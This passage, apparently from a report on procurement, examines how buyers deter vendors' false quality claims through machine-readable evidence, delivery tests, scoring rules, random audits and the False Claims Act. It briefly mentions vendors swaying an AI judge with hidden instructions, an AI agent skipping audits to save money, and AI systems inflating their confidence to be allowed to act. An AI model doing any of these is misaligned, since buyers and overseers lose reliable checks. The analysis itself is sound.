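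The department's main reason for the suspension was cost. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, cited "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. Small businesses make up about three quarters of defence contractors. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Much of the complaint about expense is about meeting the security requirements rather than getting certified, according to RADICL's *What the CMMC Phase II Pause Means for Your Compliance Program*. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that those requirements remain "intact and enforceable", so the suspension does not remove that expense. A firm could save much of it by skipping the security work and reporting a good score anyway.

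Assessors were also scarce. RADICL, a security vendor, reported figures from a town hall showing that 1,866 assessments had been completed, while 118,000 to 180,000 contractors would eventually need one. There were 1,082 certified assessors, and each assessment takes three, so they could form about 360 teams. Even at the lower count of contractors, each team would have to finish about two assessments a week to assess every contractor every three years. GAO had warned in March that the department had not worked out what to do if private assessors could not meet the demand.

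Outside assessment would also have had the weakness Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, because the contractor hires and pays its own assessor. A Defense Department audit, described in Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks*, found that the programme had authorised two assessment organisations that had not signed the code of professional conduct, and had approved four without confirming that their quality control leads held the required certifications.

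Opinion on the pause follows people's interests fairly closely. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that there is no substitute for third-party verification and that self-attestation had already failed.

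Contractors' own doubts are more telling. Their self-assessment scores reached a record high in August 2026, yet *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors were unsure the scores were right. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described a similar pattern in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, two companies that sell compliance products or services to these firms. Higher scores could reflect better security, or firms could have learned to score themselves generously. A false score can still bring a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* notes.

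### Evidence that software can read

Davies also wants the programme to rely less on assessments that describe a single point in time, according to SC Media. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a civilian programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, has already moved in that direction. Traditionally, a provider wrote hundreds of pages describing its security, and an outside assessor reviewed them. In 2025 FedRAMP began a pilot called 20x, which asks providers to show that they meet a shorter list of security indicators. Providers automate the tests where they can and submit the results in a machine-readable format.

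A provider could supply a file, updated daily, that lists every account and how its owner logs in, instead of a paragraph promising that all staff use multifactor authentication. A simple program can then count the accounts without multifactor authentication. Padding, confident prose and hidden instructions don't affect the count, so the buyer avoids most of the ways vendors can sway a language model.

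A file in this format can still be false, because the provider could edit it or leave out the accounts that fail. A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the issuer was honest. The evidence is stronger when it comes straight from someone with no stake in the award, such as the company that hosts the provider's servers, because the provider would then need that company's help to lie. Small defence contractors may find such evidence hard to supply, since a machine shop with a few old computers may have no system that can produce the file.

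## Testing what is delivered against what was claimed

A certificate describes something a vendor made or tested earlier, and the vendor may ship something else. The buyer can instead test the goods when they arrive and pay only if they match the claim. Suppose vendor B again claims that its product is worth 120 (in thousands of dollars) and wins at a price just under 80. B spends 50 making the product whether or not the buyer accepts it. If the test catches the shortfall more than three times in eight, B loses money on average by lying, even though its only penalty is not being paid.

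This works only if B can't recover its cost after a rejection. If it can sell the rejected product elsewhere for 50, rejection costs it nothing and lying is still worth trying. Tests can also be wrong, so an honest vendor may not be paid. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, designed an auction that ends in an imperfect test and worked out how vendors would bid in it.

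### The rules

The buyer wants to estimate some quantity, such as average household spending, and buys data from one of several firms. The firms' data differ in noise, measured by the variance *V* of a single answer, so a lower *V* means better data. Averaging *n* answers gives an expected squared error of *V/n*. Each firm privately knows its *V* and its cost per answer. The buyer puts a price β on each unit of squared error, so its total loss is β*V/n* plus what it pays the firm.

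Each firm names a price per answer, *p*, and a claimed variance, *v*. The buyer computes

score = p × v

and the lowest score wins. The score measures the price of a fixed amount of information, because data that are twice as noisy take twice as many answers to reach the same accuracy. If *s* is the runner-up's score, the winner's terms are

price per answer = s / v

number of answers = √β × v / √s.

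This is the number of answers that minimises the buyer's loss at that price. The buyer then estimates the variance from the delivered answers. If the estimate is above *v*, the buyer voids the contract and pays nothing, although the firm has already paid to collect the data. If only one firm bids, the buyer uses a maximum score fixed in advance in place of the runner-up's score.

The total payment, price times quantity, is √(β*s*), which does not depend on anything the winner reported. As in the second-score auction, a firm's own bid cannot raise what it receives, but it does change how much data the firm has to supply.

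### Why exaggeration pays without the test

Suppose β is 1,000,000 and two survey firms bid. Firm C collects answers for $4 each with a variance of 16, so its true score is 64. Firm D collects answers for $10 each with a variance of 10, so its true score is 100. If both are honest, C wins. The buyer orders 1,600 answers at $6.25 each and pays $10,000. C spends $6,400 collecting them and makes $3,600.

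Without a test, C could claim a variance of 8. It would still receive $10,000 but would have to supply only 800 answers, so its profit would rise to $6,800 and the buyer's squared error would double. D could also gain by claiming a variance of 5. It would beat C with a score of 50, collect $8,000 for 625 answers that cost it $6,250, and make $1,750 on a contract it should have lost.

Now suppose the test reveals the true variance exactly. If C claims anything below 16, it fails and loses all it spent on collection. If it claims 20, it passes but must supply 2,000 answers for the same $10,000, which cuts its profit to $2,000, so its best claim is 16. D can pass only by claiming 10 or more, and at 10 it would spend $12,500 on answers that the buyer would pay $8,000 for, so it prefers to lose. In general, a firm that wins with a claim that passes the test makes money only if its true score is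 below the runner-up's. Bidding its true cost and true variance makes it win in exactly those cases, and Hu and colleagues prove that bidding this way is a dominant strategy for every firm.

### A test that makes mistakes

In practice the buyer sees only a sample, and the variance it measures in honest data exceeds the true variance about half the time. A test with no tolerance would therefore void about half of all honest contracts, and C would lose $1,400 on average by telling the truth. Hu and colleagues show that an honest winner avoids an expected loss only if its chance of passing is at least its own score divided by the runner-up's, which for C is 64 percent. Under a test with no tolerance, honest reporting is profitable only for a firm whose score is less than about half its nearest rival's.

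They recommend a lenient test, which subtracts a safety margin from the measured variance before comparing it with the claim. The buyer can choose the margin so that honest firms fail 5 percent of the time. For C's 1,600 answers, with a variance of 16, that margin is about 0.9. The table shows C's average profit in dollars for various claims, assuming normally distributed answers.

| Claimed variance | Answers C must supply | No test | Strict test | Lenient test |
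|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 | 6,800 | −3,200 | −3,200 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 4,000 | −5,550 | −1,250 |
| 16 (the truth) | 1,600 | 3,600 | −1,400 | 3,100 |
| 16.4 | 1,640 | 3,450 | 1,050 | 3,350 |
| 17.3 | 1,730 | 3,100 | 3,000 | 3,100 |

Under either test, C does best by claiming slightly worse data than it has. Its best claim is about 17.3 under the strict test and 16.4 under the lenient one. Here the stricter test makes an honest firm's claim less accurate, because the firm understates its quality by more, and the firm also earns less.

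Even under the lenient test, a false failure means C loses the $10,000 payment and still bears its $6,400 of costs. If C reports the exact truth, a 5 percent chance of a false failure lowers its average profit by $500. C can avoid most of that loss by supplying an extra 40 answers to support a more cautious claim.

Hu and colleagues prove a general version for any number of firms. A firm whose true variance is *V* does nearly as well as it possibly can by reporting

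variance = V + τ

price = cost / (1 − λ),

whatever its rivals bid. The buffer τ protects it against an unlucky sample, and λ is an upper limit on its remaining chance of failing. The firm marks up its price because it pays for the data even when it fails. If λ is 1 percent, C asks for $4.04 instead of $4. This keeps it from winning when the runner-up is so close that the payment would not cover the risk.

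Both adjustments shrink as the buyer orders more data. If large errors in the measured variance are as rare as they are with normal data, τ, λ and the most a firm could still gain from a cleverer report all fall at least as fast as √(log *N* / *N*), where *N* is the smallest number of answers the buyer might order. Raising *N* from 1,600 to 160,000 cuts this bound by a factor of about eight.

The buyer also does almost as well as if it had known every firm's quality from the start. In the example, its total loss is $20,000, against $16,000 if it could buy from C at cost. That 25 percent gap is the usual result of letting the runner-up set the terms. As the buyer orders more data, the extra loss from the noisy test disappears, but the gap remains.

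### A simulation with image labels

Hu and colleagues also simulated a case where claims are harder to check by eye. A buyer pays for human labels on a set of photographs to measure how often its image classifier agrees with people. A vendor can promise and deliver ten labels per image, yet reuse old labels or hire people who give nearly identical answers. Vendors therefore state the effective number of independent labels they provide per image. The ten simulated vendors had true numbers between 2 and 10, and the simulation used a real collection of human labels.

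With no test, a vendor did best by overstating its figure as much as possible. Either test brought its best claim much closer to the truth, though vendors still did best by understating very slightly under the lenient test and much more under the strict one. As the buyer placed more value on accuracy and ordered more labels, the best claims moved closer to the truth, considerably faster under the lenient test. The lenient test also made bidding worthwhile for many more types of vendor.

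In a second simulation, with normally distributed data and orders as small as about 15 answers, the lenient test's safety margin was wide for small samples, and firms did best to exaggerate slightly. Under the strict test, their best claims were still too cautious. A lenient test therefore suits large orders, while a buyer with a few dozen units has to choose between tolerating some exaggeration and failing honest vendors. Both simulations calculate one vendor's best reply when all the others are honest, so neither shows how real firms, or AI agents bidding for them, would behave.

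### Where such a test works

The buyer needs many units that it can measure in the same way. Survey answers, labelled images, translated pages and batches of machine parts qualify, but a single roof or a management plan does not. An AI agent could test every delivery at little cost. The design also assumes that quality can be expressed as one number, in which case the buyer does best to order everything from one firm. The buyer would need to split the order if vendors covered different regions or if it wanted protection against one source's bias, and Hu and colleagues leave that problem open.

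They also treat each vendor's quality as fixed. A vendor that can choose how well to do the job would put its effort into whatever the test measures. In the survey example the test measures noise, and a firm could pass it by making up answers that vary less than real ones would. Every vendor in the model delivers genuine data, so a buyer would need a separate check for made-up answers, such as calling back a few of the people interviewed.

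The buyer also has a reason to cheat. In the main version of the model, it keeps the data even when it voids the contract, so falsely reporting that the data failed the test saves it $10,000. Vendors can guard against this if the test is a published calculation that they can repeat on their own copy of the data. They would have much less protection if an AI model judged the delivery by a rubric.

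### Paying vendors for accurate forecasts

Some vendors do not know their own quality exactly. For example, a contractor may be unsure whether it will finish on time. The buyer can encourage an honest estimate with a *proper scoring rule*, which pays the contractor based on its forecast and the actual outcome, so that it earns the most on average by reporting its true belief.

The Brier score, one of the best-known scoring rules, deducts the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a contractor thinks it has a 40 percent chance of finishing on time. If it forecasts 0.4, its average deduction is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. If it forecasts 0.7, the average deduction is 0.33. The increase of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 exaggeration. The increase is always the square of the gap between the forecast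 and what the contractor believes.

In Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft (2017), *Multi-dimensional procurement auction under uncertain and asymmetric information*, vendors spend money to estimate the quality they will produce, then bid that estimate and a cost. The best score wins, as in a second-score auction, and the buyer makes an initial payment based on the claimed quality. After delivery, the buyer makes a second payment, which can be negative. On average, the second payment cancels an honest winner's initial payment and replaces it with one based on the quality delivered. The second payment also includes a fee, set by a proper scoring rule, that rewards a careful and truthful estimate.

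Replacing the initial payment matters most for vendor B. If B claims 120 and beats A's score of 40, its final payment is the delivered value minus the runner-up's score, 70 − 40 = 30. The product cost B 50, so it loses 20 by winning with a false claim. But the buyer has to put an exact money value on the quality delivered, which is harder than running a pass-or-fail test.

Scoring rules also assume that vendors care only about their average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that *proper* rules need not produce honest forecasts from people who dislike risk. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.5 brings the same deduction whatever happens, so a small firm that needs predictable income may move its forecasts toward 0.5.

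### When the forecast also wins the contract

Vendors will not report honestly if the buyer takes the simpler approach of paying the scoring-rule fee and giving the contract to those that forecast good performance. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study this problem mainly in AI systems that report their confidence and are allowed to act if it is high enough. A vendor forecasting its own performance is in the same position, because its forecast both earns a fee for accuracy and wins it work.

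A small exaggeration costs a contractor almost nothing. Suppose the largest possible deduction for a bad forecast is $100,000 and the contract is worth $9,000 in profit. A contractor that raises its forecast from an honest 0.40 to 0.41 loses $10 on average in accuracy payments. If each such increase adds one percentage point to its chance of winning, it gains $90 on average. The contractor keeps raising its forecast until another small increase would cost as much as it gains, at 0.445.

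If a contractor's chance of winning rises in a straight line with its report, every contractor exaggerates by the same 0.045, and the buyer can subtract it. But this rule would often give work to contractors that will probably be late. A buyer that wants only contractors with at least a 40 percent chance of finishing on time needs a sharp cutoff, and Lovén and Tarkoma prove that its best rule is never a straight line. They credit earlier work by Boutilier, by Othman and Sandholm, and by Chen and colleagues for the basic conflict, and add that the buyer creates it by choosing its best rule.

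The buyer can still pick the right contractors if it expects them to exaggerate and raises the cutoff to match. With a cutoff at 0.4, a contractor with a true chance of just over 0.1 would gain by claiming 0.4. With a cutoff at 0.7, a contractor at exactly 0.4 breaks even by claiming 0.7, and anyone below that would lose. All the contractors the buyer wants qualify, and those between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7. As with Perez-Richet and Skreta's raised pass mark, the buyer learns who qualifies without getting honest reports.

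The penalties may also have to be very large. With the same cutoff, if winning is worth $30,000, as it was to vendor B, the largest deduction would have to be about $333,000. Even if the buyer accepted only forecasts of complete certainty, the largest deduction would have to be at least $83,000, which is more than the price of B's whole contract and more than many small vendors could pay. Hu and colleagues' test avoids the problem of small exaggerations going almost unpenalized, because with a large sample a modest exaggeration can cost the vendor its entire payment.

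### Twenty-five million gowns

A British case shows the risk of paying before checking. In June 2020 the Department of Health and Social Care agreed to buy 25 million sterile surgical gowns from PPE Medpro, a new company, for £122 million. It paid between 8 July and 28 August. The gowns reached Britain between August and October, and the first recorded inspection, on 11 September, relied partly on photographs. The department sent a rejection notice just before Christmas. It later tested some gowns, and 103 of 140 failed, according to trial evidence reported in *DHSC wins £122m case against peer-backed PPE firm* (Dunton, 2025).

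The department won its case in October 2025, but not because of those tests. The contract allowed no more than one non-sterile gown in a million. Experts on both sides agreed that buyers cannot adequately test for sterility, because testing a gown destroys its sterility (Cockerill, 2025, *The Secretary of State for Health and Social Care v PPE Medpro*). A buyer would have to test about three million gowns without a failure to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a million were non-sterile. A small sample can reveal a very bad batch, but it cannot show that a batch meets the contract's standard. A gown that fails months later may also have been contaminated in storage.

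Manufacturers therefore prove sterility through the process, by measuring how many microbes are on sample gowns, working out the radiation dose needed to kill them, and keeping the records. The court found that the contract required this proof and that Medpro never produced it, so Medpro was in breach. Medpro had supplied valid paperwork for one factory, including the number of the outside body that certified its process, but a different factory made the gowns. Officials considering a further offer from Medpro that October also found that a test report bearing the name of the testing company Intertek was not genuine.

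The court ruled that the department had lost the right to reject the gowns through its delay, because its agent could have inspected them in China. The department recovered the full price as damages only because the gowns had no realistic alternative use or buyer, according to the summary of the High Court's judgment in *Department of Health and Social Care v PPE Medpro Limited* (2025). It also claimed more than £8 million for storage but received none of it, since it relied on a spreadsheet that its witness could not explain.

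With interest, Medpro owed about £148 million. It had filed for administration, a form of insolvency, the day before the judgment, according to STV News' *PPE firm linked to Michelle Mone wound up after being ordered to...*. Its balance sheet showed less than £1 million, and the tax authority was claiming another £39 million, according to Jones (2026) in *Mone and Barrowman sued personally as liquidators chase PPE Medpro millions*. The liquidators are now suing six people and five companies linked to the firm. The government had recovered nothing by 21 October 2026, according to *It’s been a year since Tory peer Michelle Mone-linked PPE firm missed...* (Mahmood, 2026), an article on a left-wing news site.

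## Random audits and penalties

Some buyers cannot test every delivery, because testing costs too much or faults show only in use. They can instead run *audits*, inspecting some contracts after signing them and penalising any vendor whose claim proves false. Vendor B gains $30,000 by claiming that its product is worth $120,000, so audits deter it only if it expects to lose at least $30,000 in penalties.

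### The deterrence condition

B receives 80 and has already spent 50 on the product. If an audit exposes the false claim, B repays the 80 and pays a fine *F* on top. If this happens with probability *p*, B's average profit from lying is

30 − p(80 + F).

An honest B loses the contest and earns nothing, so lying is no longer profitable once *p*(80 + *F*) reaches 30. The table shows the chance of detection this requires and the audit cost per contract, assuming each audit costs the buyer 10 and always exposes a false claim.

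| Fine | Chance of detection needed | Average audit cost per contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 3.75 |
| 220 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 520 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 2,920 | 1% | 0.10 |

If auditors never err and vendors can always pay, the cheapest policy seems to be a huge fine and very rare audits, because an inspection takes an engineer's time while a fine only transfers money. Economists have debated this conclusion since Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime.

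If auditors spot B's shortfall only half the time, the buyer must audit twice as often, which means auditing 20 percent of contracts with a fine of 220 and 75 percent with no fine.

Fines also deter less when a vendor can go bankrupt. Suppose B starts with assets of *W* and holds *W* + 30 after the contract. A court cannot collect more than that, however large the fine, so B gains nothing by lying only if *p*(30 + *W*) is at least 30. A firm with assets of 270 stays honest if the chance of detection is 10 percent, but a firm with assets of 20 stays honest only if it is at least 60 percent. A shell company with no assets gains from lying unless detection is certain. PPE Medpro, the insolvent gown supplier, was close to that case. Raising the fine beyond what a court can collect does not help, but a buyer can ask for the money in advance as a deposit.

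Auditors sometimes fail honest work too. Suppose vendor A wins honestly at a price of 100 and could save 30 by shipping a lower-quality product like B's. Auditors fail 80 percent of such deliveries but also 5 percent of good ones, so cheating raises A's chance of a penalty by only 75 percentage points per audit. If a failed audit costs A its payment of 100 plus a fine of 220, the buyer has to audit 12.5 percent of contracts to keep A honest. Mistaken findings then cost an honest A an average of 2 per contract, a tenth of its profit.

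Larger and rarer fines leave that average unchanged but concentrate the risk. With a fine of 2,900, the buyer needs to audit only 1.3 percent of contracts, and an honest A faces a 1 in 1,500 chance of losing $3 million. Many small firms would rather not bid than take that risk.

### Why a lottery beats a fixed list

Suppose a buyer signs 100 contracts like this one, sets the fine at 220 and can afford ten audits, which cost 100 in total. If it always audits the ten largest contracts, or announces its choices in advance, the vendors on the other 90 know they won't be audited. B lies on all 90, and the buyer loses 10 on each instead of gaining 20, a difference of 2,700 in total. If the buyer instead picks the ten at random after delivery, every vendor faces a 10 percent chance of an audit, which is just enough to keep B honest on all 100 contracts.

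*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies an investor who can learn a borrower's income only by paying for an inspection. If the investor follows a fixed rule for when to inspect, the best contract resembles a loan, in which the borrower repays a set sum and the investor inspects only when the borrower pays less. The paper also shows that random inspection can do better. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) extends this result to people who dislike risk. Under the best policy, audits are random and people found honest receive a reward. In procurement, a small bonus after a clean audit would also compensate honest vendors for the risk of a wrong finding.

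### The temptation not to audit

Like checks before the award, audits that deter false claims only confirm honest ones. Each audit costs the buyer 10 and brings in nothing, so a buyer that decides contract by contract has an incentive to skip it.

An audit that exposes a false claim brings in 300, the price plus the fine, so auditing pays for itself only if at least one winning claim in 30 is false. If the fine goes to the national treasury and the purchasing office recovers only the price of 80, the break-even rate rises to one in eight. A buyer that cannot commit in advance to auditing will probably have to accept about that rate of false claims, since its officials would have reason to stop auditing at any lower rate.

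Software could help the buyer keep its promise to audit. A buyer might announce before bidding that it will audit every contract whose number ends in the same digit as the first national lottery result after delivery. A program could then order the inspections without asking an official, and bidders could check that the buyer had not exempted a favoured vendor. The program should follow a fixed rule, because an AI agent with a general instruction to save money would have the same reason as an official to skip each audit.

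But the buyer still owns the software and controls the budget, so it can stop the audits by shutting off either one. The Department of War, for example, spent years preparing for outside cybersecurity assessments, then suspended them before they began. An automated buyer's commitment to audit is more credible if the buyer publishes every report and pays an independent auditor in advance for a set number of audits, so that cancelling them saves nothing.

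### Village roads in Indonesia

An experiment in Indonesia tested the effect of near-certain audits. A national programme gave villages grants of about $8,800, mostly to surface dirt roads. An elected team in each village bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it spent, so the false claims came from local officials instead of vendors.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) followed 608 villages in Java that were about to build a road. In 283 of them, chosen randomly by subdistrict, officials learned before construction that the government audit agency would definitely inspect the project. The other villages faced the usual inspection chance of about 4 percent. After construction, engineers dug samples from each road to measure the materials, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had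 actually cost, and counted the gap between the reported cost and the estimate as "missing" spending.

In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7 percent of spending on the main road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages where an audit was certain. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points. Both levels depend on how much sand and gravel a builder normally loses, which he estimated by building test roads. The gap between the two groups is less sensitive to that estimate, but in one version of the analysis it shrinks to 4.8 points and is no longer statistically significant.

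Nearly all the missing money came from inflated quantities. Officials reported prices accurately, probably because an auditor can easily look up the price of gravel but cannot easily tell how much of it lies under a road. Vendors may well do the same, exaggerating the qualities that are hard to check.

Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, and gave grounds for suspicion but seldom proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main penalty was that auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. In the deterrence condition, *p* was therefore much lower than the audit rate of 100 percent, and the fine was small. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within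 two years and so had more to lose. Missing spending there fell to about 6 percent.

Some cheating also moved to hiring, which the auditors never checked. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages. On average, 30 percent of surveyed households had such work. Relatives might simply be more reliable workers, but Olken thinks favouritism is more likely, partly because the relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs.

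### Public lotteries in Brazil

Brazil's audit programme shows how a government can commit to random audits. Since 2003 the federal comptroller's office has drawn municipalities by lot, in public and together with the national lottery, and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to inspect how it spent federal money. The auditors are well-paid federal staff who do not depend on the mayors for their fees, and the office publishes their reports online and sends them to prosecutors.

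Because the draws are random, municipalities with an earlier audit should otherwise resemble those without one. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared the two groups when both came up in later draws. Corruption was about 8 percent lower in previously audited municipalities, and an audit raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police raid or a conviction, by 20 percent. Each additional audited neighbour also reduced corruption by 7.5 percent where local radio or newspapers could carry the news.

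A mayor who knew the exact odds of an audit would have learned nothing from a past one, so Avis and colleagues conclude that mayors were guessing at the risk and raised their guesses after an audit. They estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72 percent of the reduction in corruption. In their model, raising the audit probability by a tenth would cut corruption by 14.6 percent among first-term mayors and 9.3 percent among second-term mayors, who cannot run again. Raising the legal penalties by a tenth would cut it by 9.8 percent. Under the deterrence condition, the two changes should have similar effects, because the condition multiplies the chance of detection by the penalty.

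The public draw prevents officials from sparing friends, but it does not set the number of audits. The office held between one and seven lotteries a year, depending on the federal budget. A municipality's chance of an audit during a mayor's term ranged from 8.6 percent in Minas Gerais to 26.4 percent in Rio de Janeiro. A buyer with a visibly fair lottery can still let the audit rate fall too low to deter misreporting.

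In a separate experiment in Brazil, the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them, chosen by lot, a year later. This raised their annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, found that the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, a large response to a risk well below certainty. In both Brazilian studies, the auditors counted wrongdoing by officials and their suppliers together, so the results do not show how much more truthful vendors alone would become.

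### How an audit checklist changed buying in Chile

Audits also influence which procedures buyers use. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) studies how audits affected purchasing by public agencies in Chile. The comptroller gave medium-risk agencies a secret score for their importance, and in 2011 and 2012 it audited a larger share of those above certain cutoffs. Agencies just above a cutoff are much like those just below it, so differences in how they bought afterwards probably result from the audits.

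Agencies just above the cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. They then awarded 7 to 9 points less of their spending through auctions, and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts with a supplier they picked themselves. More than half of the extra direct contracts cited an emergency, a justification that officials can easily misuse. New suppliers won less often. Prices rose by 10 to 15 percent for the few standardised products that agencies had moved away from auctions and whose prices Gerardino and colleagues could compare. The result surprised the comptroller's leadership, because the government had been urging agencies to hold more auctions.

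The comptroller then ran further audits and recorded every check on 105 contracts.

| Average per contract | Auction | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 51 | 19 |
| Infractions found | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Chance of a formal follow-up investigation | 24% | 12% |

An auction has more steps than the other procedure, so the auditors' checklist had more questions about it and the officer had more chances to fail one. About 90 percent of the extra checks concerned the award of the contract, where the two procedures differ most. Officials can choose the procedure, and after an audit they chose the one with fewer checks. Few feared dismissal or prosecution, but 73 percent of the 213 officers who answered a survey rated the consequences of such infractions as at least as bad as a 5 percent pay cut.

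An AI auditor that ran every possible check on every document would make audits even harder on the buyers and vendors who keep the fullest records, because they would collect the most findings. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of the steps in an auction, examining the reason given for a direct contract more closely, or auditing direct contracts more often. Chile's comptroller adopted the last option.

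### The False Claims Act

The United States punishes vendors who lie to the government under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law that Congress strengthened in 1986. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

If vendor B sold to a federal agency, a court might measure the loss as the gap between the promised value of 120 and the delivered value of 70. B would owe triple that gap, or 150, so leaving aside the penalties, a 20 percent chance of detection would deter it. If the court counted the whole price of 80 as the loss, B would owe 240 and a 12.5 percent chance would be enough.

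The law also raises the chance of detection by letting private people sue on the government's behalf. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, which would be 22.5 to 45 of B's 150 in damages. B's profit from the lie is only 30, so it could not reliably afford to pay even one employee to keep quiet. Few people would sue over so small a contract, but the same comparison holds for large ones. Whistleblowers may offer less protection if AI tools write the bids and keep the records, since fewer employees would then know about a lie.

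False Claims Act settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, the highest ever, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest-Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) notes that this was more than double the ten-year average. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits, up from 980 the year before, and the government opened 401 matters itself. Whistleblower suits brought in more than $5.3 billion of the total.

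Procurement accounts for a small part of the total. Over $5.7 billion concerned health care, while cases in which the Defense Department was the main agency brought in $633.9 million, about 9 percent, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. The defence figure was $98.3 million in 2024 and $556.9 million in 2023, so a single large case can change the trend. One of the largest procurement settlements in the history of the False Claims Act came in 2025, according to *Key Takeaways from DOJ's FY 2025 False Claims Act Report*. The defence figure also mixes contracts with grants, and a significant part of the overall total is under appeal, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

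The government pays whistleblowers based on what it collects. Their awards equalled 18 percent of the amounts from whistleblower suits in 2024 but only 6 percent in 2025, which suggests that much of the record 2025 sum was still uncollected.

Even in a record year, the chance of detection may be low. The Justice Department highlighted nine cybersecurity fraud settlements in 2025, according to Fox Rothschild's *DOJ's 2025 FCA Statistics* (2026). At least 118,000 defence contractors would have needed an outside assessment under the suspended programme. If only one in a hundred of them had reported a false security score, nine settlements would mean that fewer than 1 percent of those contractors were caught that year. At that rate, the total penalty needed to deter vendor B would be about $3.9 million, or 49 times the price of its contract. The real chance is somewhat higher, because a lie can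 also come to light in later years. A vendor that signs a false self-assessment is probably more likely to be exposed by its own staff than by an auditor.

### Choosing whom to audit with a risk score

Buyers increasingly want software to choose which contracts to audit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contracts rest on false claims and the buyer can afford 100 audits. Random audits would find five of the false claims on average. If a model ranks the contracts by risk and its top 100 include half of the false ones, auditing those 100 would find 25.

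Paperwork may be enough to rank vendors for audit. In the villages Olken studied, a score one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist was associated with 5.5 percentage points less missing spending. Missing receipts were not enough to convict anyone, but auditors could use them to choose which villages to inspect.

Finding more lies does not necessarily deter more of them. If the buyer uses all 100 audits on the vendors with the highest scores, a vendor that expects a low score has no reason to fear an audit. Vendors can also lower their scores once they know or guess what goes into them. A dishonest firm could keep its receipts in perfect order, price its bids near the average or apply through a new company with no record. The score would then mostly identify careless firms, some of them honest.

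In an experiment on illegal fish sales in Chile, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that unpredictable inspections reduced sales more than inspections vendors could foresee.

Chile's comptroller protected its audit score by changing the weights every year and keeping even the score's existence secret. Secrecy is harder to maintain with a model that scores thousands of bids, because a firm that bids every month can compare its bids with the audits it receives. Secrecy also puts a public agency in the awkward position of defending a choice it cannot explain.

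A buyer can use a score without losing deterrence by assigning some audits at random. If it draws 70 of the 100 audits at random and uses the other 30 on the highest scores, every vendor still faces at least a 7 percent chance of an audit, which is enough to deter B if the fine rises from 220 to about 350. Random audits also provide evidence about contracts the model would not have selected. A model that learns only from the contracts it selects can miss a new kind of fraud for years.

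A buyer can also use scores to set each vendor's chance of being audited, rather than to pick out suspects. Suppose 800 of the vendors could pay a fine of 520, so a 5 percent chance of an audit is enough to keep them honest. The other 200 have assets of 70 and need a 30 percent chance. Auditing each group at its own rate takes 100 audits, while auditing everyone at 30 percent takes 300. A vendor's assets are harder to disguise than its paperwork, so this targeting is probably harder to game. But small firms would face more audits and more mistaken findings.

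*GSA seeks tech to combat government contracting fraud* (Will, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the US General Services Administration asked companies for data analytics and risk-assessment technology that could detect fraudulent or suspicious procurement, with replies due by 10 December. The request is a market survey, which may or may not lead to a tender. An agency official said that technology flags risks for further review and that "human judgment and privacy protections guide every decision".

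Reviewing a model's flags will be very important if honest vendors far outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 contracts contain a false claim, and a model flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 90 contracts with false claims and 495 honest ones, so about 85 percent of its flags would be wrong.

The agency had already announced $13 billion in suspected procurement fraud in August. The settlements it cited totaled only $117 million, and at least one case predated the current administration (Wakeman, 2026, *GSA's $13 billion fraud claim relies on cases predating task force*). Investigations take time, so some of the remaining suspected fraud may still lead to penalties. Until then, it adds little to *p*, which counts only the lies that cost a vendor money.

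## Past performance and reputation

A buyer that purchases regularly can punish a vendor, even one that cannot pay a fine, by giving the next contract to a competitor. This doesn't require going to court. It hurts only a vendor that expects to profit from future contracts, so the buyer has to let the vendor earn some profit on them.

### The premium that keeps a vendor honest

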